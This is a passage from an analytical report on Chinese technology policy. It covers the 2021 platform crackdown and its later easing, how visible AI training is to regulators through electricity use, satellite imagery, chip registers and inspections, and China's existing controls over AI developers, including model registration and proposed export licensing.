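*Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) is the best attempt to isolate the effect of regulation. It examines the antitrust guidelines for platforms, which took effect on 7 February 2021, using the difference-in-differences method over the 12 months before and after. It compares 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com already had a strong presence with 127 others that were affected by the same lockdowns and slowdown.

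Rong and colleagues report that investments in the 41 industries fell by 26.73 percent and the number of new companies by 18.72 percent, relative to other industries. They read logarithmic changes as percentages, and the true falls are about 23 and 17 percent. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, a summary by Rong, Sokol and colleagues of the version published in Management Science, gives 22.66 and 17.37 percent, almost the same as the corrected figures.

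Rong and colleagues also repeated the analysis 500 times with 41 industries picked at random, and the average effect was close to zero. Leaving out six education industries, which the tutoring ban might have distorted, barely changed the effect on investment. Investment fell at once, with the largest drop in seed and early-round funding, while the number of new companies took about two months to fall clearly.

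The big platforms had also been important investors, and they were pulling back. Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17 to 2.3 percent in December 2021, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, disbanded its strategic investment department the next month. Some small companies had hoped to be bought by one of these groups, a common way for venture funds to get their money back. The guidelines were meant to make room for new competitors, but investors concluded that any company that succeeded might become the next target.

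The study may overstate the loss to the country. If two groups of industries each received 100 investments and investors moved ten from the first to the second, the first would have 18 percent fewer than the second (90 against 110), although the total hadn't changed. Rong and colleagues found no sign that investors had moved their money abroad, but it could have moved to other Chinese industries, as the government wanted. The comparison year, which began in February 2020, is also unusual because lockdowns had made online services more attractive than almost anything else. However, if the crackdown frightened investors in every industry, the method would miss that part of the damage.

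### The order of the easing

Officials were still adding to the pressure in February 2022, when they told food-delivery companies to cut the fees they charged restaurants. Goldman Sachs analysts quoted by Gulf News saw this as a way to make rich private companies help small businesses through zero-Covid. By 15 March an index of Chinese internet shares listed in the United States had fallen 52.2 percent in 13 months. The next day Liu He's committee, which had ordered the action against bitcoin, promised to support the stock market.

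Regulators began approving new games again in April, and at the end of that month the Politburo signalled support for the platform companies. Regulators still fined Didi three months later, but the fine let the company register new users again within half a year. In December the leaders' annual economic conference made growth the priority for 2023.

Guo Shuqing said in January 2023 that the work on platforms' financial businesses was "basically" over. *China's crackdown on tech giants is 'basically' over, top official says* reports that he also wanted the platforms to lead economic growth, create jobs and compete globally. He promised support for share listings and bond sales.

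In July 2023, regulators fined Ant and closed its case, and the premier, Li Qiang, met technology companies. The NDRC praised Tencent, Meituan and Alibaba for investing in cloud computing, semiconductors and digital farming, after Alibaba and Tencent had spent more than two years as examples of what private companies shouldn't do. The party and the government then published a plan to support the private economy. In February 2025 Xi himself met business founders, including Jack Ma, and a law on promoting the private economy followed that year. The law may be a firmer promise than a speech, but Chinese courts rarely overrule regulators, so its value depends mostly on how the leaders behave.

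Investors were slow to respond. Technology shares in Hong Kong rose 4.1 percent in the days after Ant's fine, but shares in the five largest companies had fallen by between 40 and 71 percent since November 2020. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was still falling in the first quarter of 2025, when it was down by nearly half from a year earlier, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Money returned first to the industry the state most wanted. By April 2026 listings in Hong Kong were at a five-year high, which Fortune (2026) attributed to Chinese AI and tech companies such as the model developers MiniMax and Zhipu and the chip designer Biren. MERICS remains sceptical, arguing that private companies still struggle to borrow and that state funds choose projects for political reasons.

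The government continued to ban for-profit tutoring in school subjects, but it wanted families to spend more on dance, sport and other permitted classes. In 2024 it called for more household spending on education, while the education ministry published draft rules for the tutoring industry and renewed its enforcement notice. Companies such as TAL could grow again without getting their old business back.

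Officials have also put new demands on platforms since the easing. Their 2026 labour plan for the gig economy's roughly 200 million workers calls for fair wages and better social security, and urges platforms to explain how their software sets prices and to reform high commissions. The same year, regulators blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents, citing controls on exporting technology. Neither measure resembles those of summer 2021, when a company could lose its app or its main business within days.

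| What happened to the rule | Platforms and games | Tutoring and mining |
|---|---|---|
| Officials reversed it | Freeze on game licences; Didi's ban on new users | None of the main bans |
| Officials enforced it less | Campaign inspections of platforms' financial businesses, which became routine supervision | Bans on small private classes and hidden mining, with periodic drives |
| It still stands | Limits on joint lending; ban on forced exclusivity; security reviews before foreign listings; children's gaming hours | Ban on for-profit tutoring in school subjects for grades 1 to 9; ban on mining |

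### Why the government changed course

The most common explanation for the easing is that the economy was too weak to bear the crackdown any longer. The timing fits this well, since the Politburo's signal came during the Shanghai lockdown and growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022 from 8.4 percent in 2021. Guo's list of expectations also began with growth and jobs. The Carnegie Endowment finds the same pattern in Chinese AI policy since 2017, where leaders have tightened control when they felt strong and loosened it when they felt weak.

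Tutoring is the strongest evidence that concern about growth doesn't fully explain which rules were eased. The industry had employed far more young people than Alibaba and Tencent let go, and the government could have revived it at little expense by allowing profits again. It didn't, even when youth unemployment passed 20 percent. Growth concerns seem to have mattered only where the leaders had no stronger reason to keep a rule. They wanted the platforms to obey, and the platforms largely did, but allowing for-profit tutoring again would have meant giving up the policy's aim.

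Officials themselves said that they had achieved their goals. The central bank announced in July 2023 that platforms had corrected most of the main problems in their financial businesses, and *China Concludes Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp with Nearly $1 Billion Fine* (Li, 2023) reported the move to regular supervision in the same terms. PYMNTS's *China's Digital Platforms' New Phase* credits the antitrust campaign with "substantial results". The officials' account is plausible for Ant, which had raised its capital and restructured its lending, and it explains why the new rules stayed in force when the campaign ended. But the Politburo changed its tone in April 2022, more than a year before Ant's case closed and more than two years before SAMR declared Alibaba's correction complete. Officials would also have claimed success whatever their reason for stopping.

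The fall in share prices explains some of the timing but little else. Liu He's committee responded one day after the sell-off in March 2022, probably not by coincidence. But US-listed Chinese shares had already halved by August 2021, and regulators continued the crackdowns for another seven months. By then, the war in Ukraine and the threat of removal from American exchanges had added to the panic. The panic may have persuaded the leaders to reassure investors, but it can't explain policies they kept for years after prices had stabilised.

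Competition with the United States came too late to start the easing. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, both after the Politburo meeting. But rivalry explains much of what followed. In July 2023 the NDRC praised work on chips and self-driving cars, not online shopping. That month regulators also published rules for generative AI that were much softer than their April draft, after Chinese scholars objected and companies such as Baidu lobbied. The draft would have required training data and outputs to be true, accurate and objective, which no developer could guarantee.

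The wish to depend less on America can lead to crackdowns as well as easing. Angela Zhang linked the crackdown to reducing China's reliance on the West for technology and capital. Officials could pursue that aim in 2021 by squeezing shopping apps to push money and engineers towards chips, and in 2023 by courting the same companies, which leaders now viewed more favourably because they were building AI models and buying chips.

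The most likely explanation is that the slowdown and the lockdowns started the easing, the market panic brought the first reassurance forward, and competition with America kept the easing going after growth recovered somewhat in 2023. The order of events supports this, but a single shift from crackdown to easing is too little evidence to prove it. By 2025 two of these pressures had begun to conflict, because the release of DeepSeek's R1 model had made leaders more confident in Chinese AI while the economy remained weak. The Carnegie Endowment notes that technological confidence and economic growth had not moved in opposite directions since 2017, and it declines to predict which will prevail.

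## How easily the state can see an industry, from mining farms to AI training

If China's leaders decided to halt frontier AI, officials would first have to find it. In 2021 they could find a large bitcoin mine from its electricity account, but they often learned about private tutors only when somebody reported them. AI work falls at both ends of this range. Training a very large model is about as easy to spot as running several mines, but a researcher can test a new training method on a machine that draws no more power than a few ovens.

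### What gives an activity away

Electricity use is a good way to spot an activity that needs a lot of power day and night, because most businesses use less at night and a high, flat line stands out in the meter readings. Chinese officials already collect much of this information. A 2021 notice on energy metering from the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation, *上海市市场监督管理局关于做好2021年能源计量重点工作的通知*, required the city's largest energy users to upload their consumption to an online monitoring system or face correction orders and penalties.

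Buildings and special equipment make an industry easier to see because inspectors can learn to recognise them. A company that applies for a licence gives the state its name and address. Payments leave records, a large staff means more people who might talk, and inspectors can find a business through its advertising as easily as customers can. Whether people complain depends on whether they lose from the activity. Parents whose tutoring centre had gone bankrupt wanted their money back, but parents who had found a good private tutor usually kept quiet.

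Officials can also combine weak signs. Mining machines connect to mining pools over the internet, so investigators can trace their internet addresses and match them to electricity accounts. According to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021), Jiangsu province found about 4,500 of these addresses, using some 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day in total. That averages 2.4 kilowatts per address, or roughly one mining machine each. Their combined use was 0.01 percent of the province's demand, far too little to notice in its electricity totals.

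About a fifth of the Jiangsu addresses belonged to public institutions. In neighbouring Zhejiang, inspectors found four machines with 32 graphics cards at a vocational college, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Hunts Down Illicit Crypto Miners, Raids 20 Government Offices*. But public institutions are the easiest places to search, and the amount of hidden mining that returned suggests that officials missed a great deal elsewhere.

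The table scores each activity on these signs and on internet connections. A 2 means officials could find most cases from that sign alone, a 1 means it helps alongside other evidence, and a 0 means it is of little or no use. The scores are rough judgements.

| Sign | Large mines | Small mines | Tutoring companies | Private tutors | Platform companies | Large AI training runs | Small AI experiments |
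|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Buildings | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Special equipment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Licences | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Payments | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Staff | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Advertising | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Complaints and tip-offs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Internet connections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

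One strong sign can be enough for the state to see an industry, so adding up the columns would be misleading. Large mines score low on staff and advertising, but officials still closed them within weeks. Platform companies score highest because they have to be public to do business, and so does a company that sells a chatbot.

### One training run, one mine and one flat

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, an American research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated in 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model Grok 4.

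Suppose a developer does this on 200,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they run at 35 percent of that speed.

- Speed: 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- Time: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 7.1 million seconds, or about 83 days
- Energy: 300 megawatts × 83 days × 24 hours ≈ 0.6 terawatt-hours

The 300 megawatts covers the chips, the other equipment and the cooling. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt would supply around a million American homes, so this run would draw about as much power as 300,000 homes.

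Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 0.31 terawatt-hours of electricity, about half as much as in the example. Its estimate is lower because it uses 246 million chip-hours rather than about 400 million, and about 1.3 kilowatts per chip rather than 1.5. On Epoch's figures, 200,000 chips would draw around 250 megawatts for 51 days, and an inspector would notice that load as well as the one in the example.

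The best available comparison for a mining farm is American. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The table below assumes that the lights, laptop and air conditioner in a tutor's flat draw one kilowatt during ten hours of lessons a week.

| | Power while running | Electricity over 83 days |
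|---|---|---|
| Training run | 300 MW | 0.6 TWh |
| Average American mining site | 75 MW | 0.15 TWh |
| Tutor's flat | 1 kW | about 120 kWh |

The training run uses as much electricity as four average mines or about five million tutors, and 28 times as much per day as all the mining addresses that Jiangsu found. The largest American mines reach 500 megawatts, so a training run of this size would not be the largest load an electricity company had ever supplied. Electricity use doesn't reveal a tutor's flat, because the flat would use about as much power if the family were watching television.

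### Finding the building

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside. Epoch AI's analysts search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables are still visible.

Satellites are good at spotting data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory explain that a data centre of this size usually has cooling towers, which look odd on a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or hospital. They rely on a computer program by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. This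 is only one open study, as they admit, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that satellites and other methods can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Analysts who already know where to look can measure quite small sites. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* puts one American site at 16 megawatts, based on its buildings and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* judges that a building was in use because its spinning fans left coloured traces in the image. But Epoch's searches begin with news, company announcements and earlier research, and they can miss sites below 100 megawatts. In November 2026 its database covered an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 78 percent).

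Satellite images can't show which chips are in a building or what they are computing, but they are better for checking claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found inconsistencies.

Most of this research asks how one country could catch another cheating. Anyone can buy satellite images, but drones need permission to fly and electricity records need the utility's help. Beijing can use all three within China. When Sichuan closed its bitcoin mines, according to Hong Kong Free Press, a notice required power companies to stop supplying them by that Sunday and local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation". A foreign government checking whether China had stopped would have satellites, its spies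 and whatever access Beijing allowed.

China's boom in data centres makes power use a weaker sign of AI training. In 2021 Shanghai planned a first batch of about 30,000 new data-centre racks at 6 kilowatts each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's call for projects, *上海市经济信息化委 市发展改革委关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知*. The whole batch came to 180 megawatts, less than the example run would have needed. Companies have since built much larger sites, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A 300-megawatt load could therefore come from training a new model, answering customers' questions or ordinary cloud work.

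The objection is strong against anyone relying on power data alone, but weaker against a government that can send inspectors, because the boom also produces planning applications, grid connections and land deals. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese ones. Even if China had 1,000 of them, the list would be far shorter than its education ministry's list of tutoring institutions. Inspectors would find it harder to work out what the machines were doing once they arrived.

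### Registering the chips

A chip register would not depend on how much power a site used. Advanced AI chips come from very few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. This would work for small clusters as well as large ones, though a thief could build a small one by diverting fewer chips.

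Chips that companies already own are harder to register. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China with no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for five runs like the one in the example if a single owner had them all, which is very unlikely.

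Beijing could register Chinese-made chips through the makers' sales records. American chips would be harder to register, because some entered China in breach of US export controls. The owners of those chips have good reason to stay off any list that might leak, even if Beijing promised not to punish them.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Measurements from outside a data centre give only clues about what its chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous on-site checks of how declared clusters use their chips. Its commentary says that power draw, heat and network traffic can reveal something about the work inside, but that reasonable assurance would probably require a combination of cameras, features built into the chips and inspectors in the building.

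*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the possible checks into six layers. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper covers uses of thousands of chips for several months, about the scale of a serious training run.

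The sensors would help an inspector check the operator's records of how the chips were used. In the example, 200,000 chips running for 83 days provide about 400 million chip-hours. The inspector could ask the operator to account for them, rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the total matched the power readings. If the records explained only 300 million chip-hours, the inspector would ask what the chips had done for the other 100 million. The gap could be idle time or bad records, but it would be too large to be a few researchers' experiments.

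*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. These checks would be easier if every chip had a unique number. The paper also notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and intelligence.

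Baker and colleagues think determined operators could get round the hardware checks until engineers have developed them much further. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are closer to ready, but their value depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. Beijing has an advantage here too, because an engineer who reports a private company to the Chinese government takes a much smaller risk than one who reports a secret government project to foreign inspectors.

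### Smaller runs and fine-tuning

Training a frontier model on a smaller cluster would take too long. On 10,000 chips, the example run would take four and a half years, and competitors would have moved on by then. A developer that wants a frontier model within a few months needs a site large enough for satellites to find.

Lower limits are much harder to enforce. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. At the speeds in the example, 10,000 chips would pass that limit in a little over three days and 1,000 chips in about a month. Other proposals set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁷ would be far easier to enforce but would have allowed Grok 4.

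Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, often to make it better at particular tasks, and it usually takes much less computing than the original run. The draft treaty's limit for fine-tuning is 10²³ FLOP, which 100 chips could reach in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a load of around 100 kilowatts is similar to those of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Electricity data would be little use at this scale, so officials would have to rely on a chip register, cloud companies' records of who rents their machines, and informants.

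Small-scale AI work would be easier to find than private tutors, because the best-equipped companies are few and well known, and they do much of that work in the same data centres as their large training runs. A regulator with inspectors in those buildings could check both, but it would still miss small teams it didn't know about.

### Models that already exist

Officials can easily find a company that runs a public chatbot, because it needs customers, an app and a way to collect payments. They could take the service offline using the powers they already have over AI companies. The computers behind it are harder to recognize. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and running finished models each use about a third of AI's electricity, and notes that running finished models is well suited to widely spread sites. Very heavy use of AI might still show up in productivity figures or company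 accounts, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes among the signs to watch.

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that costs almost nothing to copy. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in 2025, people around the world downloaded them, and no order from Beijing could delete those copies. A copy stored on a disk uses no electricity and needs no staff. Even private tutoring is easier to police in this respect, because tutors have to keep giving lessons.

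Governments could require chips to run only approved models. Scher (2026) lists this in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* as one of 28 ways to check compliance with a halt, but says the closest precedent, copy protection for digital media, has a poor record. The rule would also work only on chips that officials were already monitoring.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the halt. If the aim is to prevent more capable models, old copies are a tolerable gap, because a stored model doesn't improve. But published weights give small teams a starting point for fine-tuning, so every release before a halt would leave officials with more small-scale development to detect afterwards.

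### Research on algorithms

Research on better training methods is the hardest part of AI work to see. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing it took to develop each of 36 innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Limiting every researcher to eight H100s would still have allowed half of these innovations. Eight chips need about 12 kilowatts at the example's rate. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable", even though this weakens the case for the international halt that Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed.

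But counting innovations gives small and large improvements equal weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much computing each one saves and finds that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. They are the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both save much more in large runs than in small ones. If the next big improvements are similar, a halt on large runs would prevent much of their benefit, even if someone discovered them on a small machine.

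The discovery itself may still take little computing power, since Google researchers trained the original transformer in 2017 on a single machine with eight graphics chips. An idea like that could spread before anyone knew how important it was. Scher proposes reviewing the code of training runs in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. This could stop researchers from using their results at scale, though it wouldn't find the researchers themselves.

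The researchers may be easier to find than their machines. Scher thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development, and inspectors could interview the most important of them. A reward scheme for whistleblowers could follow the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

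The tutoring ban is a reason to be cautious about that estimate, because many tutors kept teaching privately for parents who paid well. Illegal AI research is less attractive than illegal tutoring because few families would pay for a new training method, but a rich company or a foreign government might pay a great deal for one.

If AI systems come to do most AI research, as Scher thinks likely within several years, a secret project would need computing power but few people. Interviews and whistleblowers would then be much less useful for detecting it.

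### As algorithms improve

The 300-megawatt figure reflects only what one model needed in 2025. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the computing needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. Progress at the frontier came mostly from using nearly 5,000 times as much computing.

If the computing needed to match Grok 4 fell by two-thirds each year, an 83-day run would need about 7,400 chips and 11 megawatts after three years, close to the point where satellite detection stops being reliable. After five years it would need about 800 chips and 1.2 megawatts, about as much power as a medium-sized office building uses. More efficient chips would bring both dates forward. The full 8,000-fold fall would reduce the requirement to about 25 chips, but that was the largest fall in the study and may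 not apply to a model as capable as Grok 4.

The newest models, by contrast, are using more power. Since mid-2024 the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If the largest training runs grew at the same rate, they would use 12 times as much power after three years, or about 3.6 gigawatts. A government could therefore still detect attempts to build the world's most capable model, while a small company could build a model as capable as today's best without being noticed. To keep covering the same capabilities, the government would have to lower its limit every year and inspect more and smaller sites.

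Stockpiles of chips also matter because companies may keep buying them during a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which computing capacity doubles every six months. A country that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips, so the other country would have less time to find out and respond.

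In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep to the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the beginning. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the exact months mean little. The finding that the agreement becomes harder to sustain over time is more believable, because it depends only on chips accumulating during the pause and on more chips making secret work faster. Officials who could find a hidden project within a year might be quick enough at the start of a halt but too slow two years later.

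## The controls Beijing already holds over AI developers

Once officials had found a training run, they would still need a way to stop it. China regulates AI more closely than most countries, but nearly all its AI rules apply when a company offers a model to the public, takes foreign money or sends technology abroad, so they barely affect a company that trains a model and keeps it in-house. To stop the training itself, officials would have to use their control over the supply of chips and electricity, which they have so far used mainly to push companies towards Chinese chips.

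### Registration before release

Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation software could sway public opinion have had to file details of their algorithms with the CAC, the internet regulator. The filing is due within ten working days after launch, so the CAC learns which companies run which algorithms, but the requirement doesn't delay launches.

Generative AI faces a stricter procedure under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other bodies. A company must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain how a national standard from April 2025 divides this into two steps. The company submits documents on its training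 data, on how its staff labelled the data, and on its plans for monitoring the model in use. The model must then pass tests for 31 risks, including banned political content, discrimination and unreliable answers. (None of this team is the Angela Zhang of *High Wire*.)

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train the largest model in the world and use it to write the laboratory's code without registering the model.

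The CAC could still hurt developers by refusing to register anything new, much as the games regulator stopped issuing licences for eight months. Companies would keep selling the models they had already registered, though an old model loses its appeal faster than an old game. There is no sign of a freeze so far. According to *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the national register had 1,245 services by the end of October 2026. It took three years to reach 1,112, growing by about 30 a month, then added 133 in September and October. Another 955 apps that run on registered models had signed up with local authorities. These figures count services, so they don't show how many models or companies exist.

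The CAC has also punished companies after their products were released. In April 2026 it penalised three apps, including the video editor Jianying, for failing to label AI-generated content, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), a machine-compiled news digest. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) treats such cases as a turn to tougher enforcement, but they concerned labels and did not restrict how anyone trained a model.

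One newer rule does cover research. In March 2026 several regulators jointly issued measures on ethical review, summarised by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees to review it, and some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs review by experts. These reviews could in principle stop a project before it produces a model, but in most cases the committee belongs to the organisation it is reviewing.

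### What companies win by bargaining

In *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, from his newsletter ChinAI, the political scientist and translator Jeffrey Ding argues that foreigners underestimate how often Chinese companies resist the government. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, refused to hand over customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme.

He also cites the softening of the 2023 measures on generative AI, whose final text asked developers only to take effective measures to improve their training data. The technical standard that companies use to prepare for registration was also softened. An early version required a blacklist of data sources, and later versions dropped it.

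The rules on human-like AI are the best recent example. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025, partly because people were becoming addicted to AI companions. It covered services for the public in mainland China that imitate human personality and ways of talking. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a heated reaction in China's AI community.

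Much of the trouble came from a clause about training data. Under the existing standard, a company can train its models on users' conversations by default, as long as users can reach the opt-out switch within four clicks. The draft would have required companies to get each user's separate consent first. In a commentary translated by ChinAI, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities company, expected AI companies to object collectively, because good training data is already scarce and conversations help them fine-tune their models. Many users would probably refuse if an app asked them directly.

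Consultation closed on 25 January, and five agencies adopted the final rules on 10 April, according to Digital Policy Alert. The final version was much narrower. It covers only services offering sustained emotional interaction and leaves out customer-service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, which relays Geopolitechs' analysis. The rules therefore don't apply to some of the products companies most wanted to sell to businesses.

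The evidence that lobbying caused this is circumstantial. Objections came before the change, but officials may have decided for themselves that a rule about emotional dependence shouldn't cover a bot that tracks parcels. The rules still affected the services they continued to cover. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their customisable human-like agents as the deadline approached. Only one of the 133 services that joined the national register in September and October was for human-like interaction.

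Companies have mostly won changes to the wording and scope of rules, and they did so from ministries while the leaders wanted AI to grow, as Angela Zhang's theory would predict for a period of easing. Jack Ma challenged financial regulators in public and lost Ant Group's planned stock market listing. If the Politburo ordered a halt, companies would have little hope of overturning it, but they would still argue about the details. They might ask whether fine-tuning counted as training, or whether a run that had already started could finish.

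### Foreign buyers and foreign money

Moving its headquarters abroad evidently did not put Manus, a developer of AI agents, beyond Beijing's reach. The company had moved from China to Singapore before it signed a deal in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. China's commerce ministry reviewed the sale, and then a security review led by the NDRC, the planning commission, forced the companies to reverse it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

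The government also controls who can invest. Quartz reported in July 2026 that Beijing had told several leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, to get approval before accepting American capital. Regulators had opened inquiries into other AI companies that had moved overseas, and in June the government extended its scrutiny to cross-border deals involving Chinese capital, technology or data.

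These powers can stop a sale or a funding round. Their effect on training depends on whether a company can find money elsewhere. Like the online tutoring companies, AI start-ups tend to spend more than they earn, so losing outside capital would hurt them. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for training from their other businesses, and a start-up that loses an American investor can turn to state funds or a Hong Kong listing. Investment controls would slow the smaller developers first and might have little effect on the largest.

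### Taking models abroad

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Quartz, citing Reuters, also described a May meeting of legal scholars whose conclusions appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The scholars recommended requiring only registration for ordinary open-source software and a security check for intermediate tools. They recommended that companies keep the most powerful systems inside China or not release them to the public.

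The ministry's proposal of 16 October, Announcement 48, was milder. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements among them. The proposed bans would cover, for example, software that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data in Chinese law.

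A developer would need a licence to transfer the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or use.

ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October, no Chinese model was thought to have passed the computing threshold, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Only four had more than 2 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the models of that size, and reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

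Developers can design around a limit on parameters. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which came out in November, builds on a model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, only the top-ten condition could cover the model. That condition is so broad that a model could qualify by leading one narrow ranking, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

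The exemptions are generous. The controls don't cover models whose weights are already public, or foreign use through a website, an app or an API, which lets other companies' software call a model. In published answers to reporters, the commerce ministry promises near-automatic licences for open-source releases. The ministry also says it consulted the main companies beforehand. The companies may have helped make the October draft milder than the scholars' scheme, although the ministry had never published a stricter version of its own.

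Comments closed on 15 November, and the bans and licences were still proposals later that month. But one requirement took effect at once, and exporters must now register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance, including transfers already under way, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list with such a requirement. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, according to an account linked to state television cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that the same account said companies could keep selling "as usual".

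Some companies changed their models before any ban existed. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Luz Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models in the autumn, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. The draft ban was probably one reason, but the companies had others. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and American developers were already restricting their most capable hacking models. Alibaba can also charge for access to a model that nobody can download.

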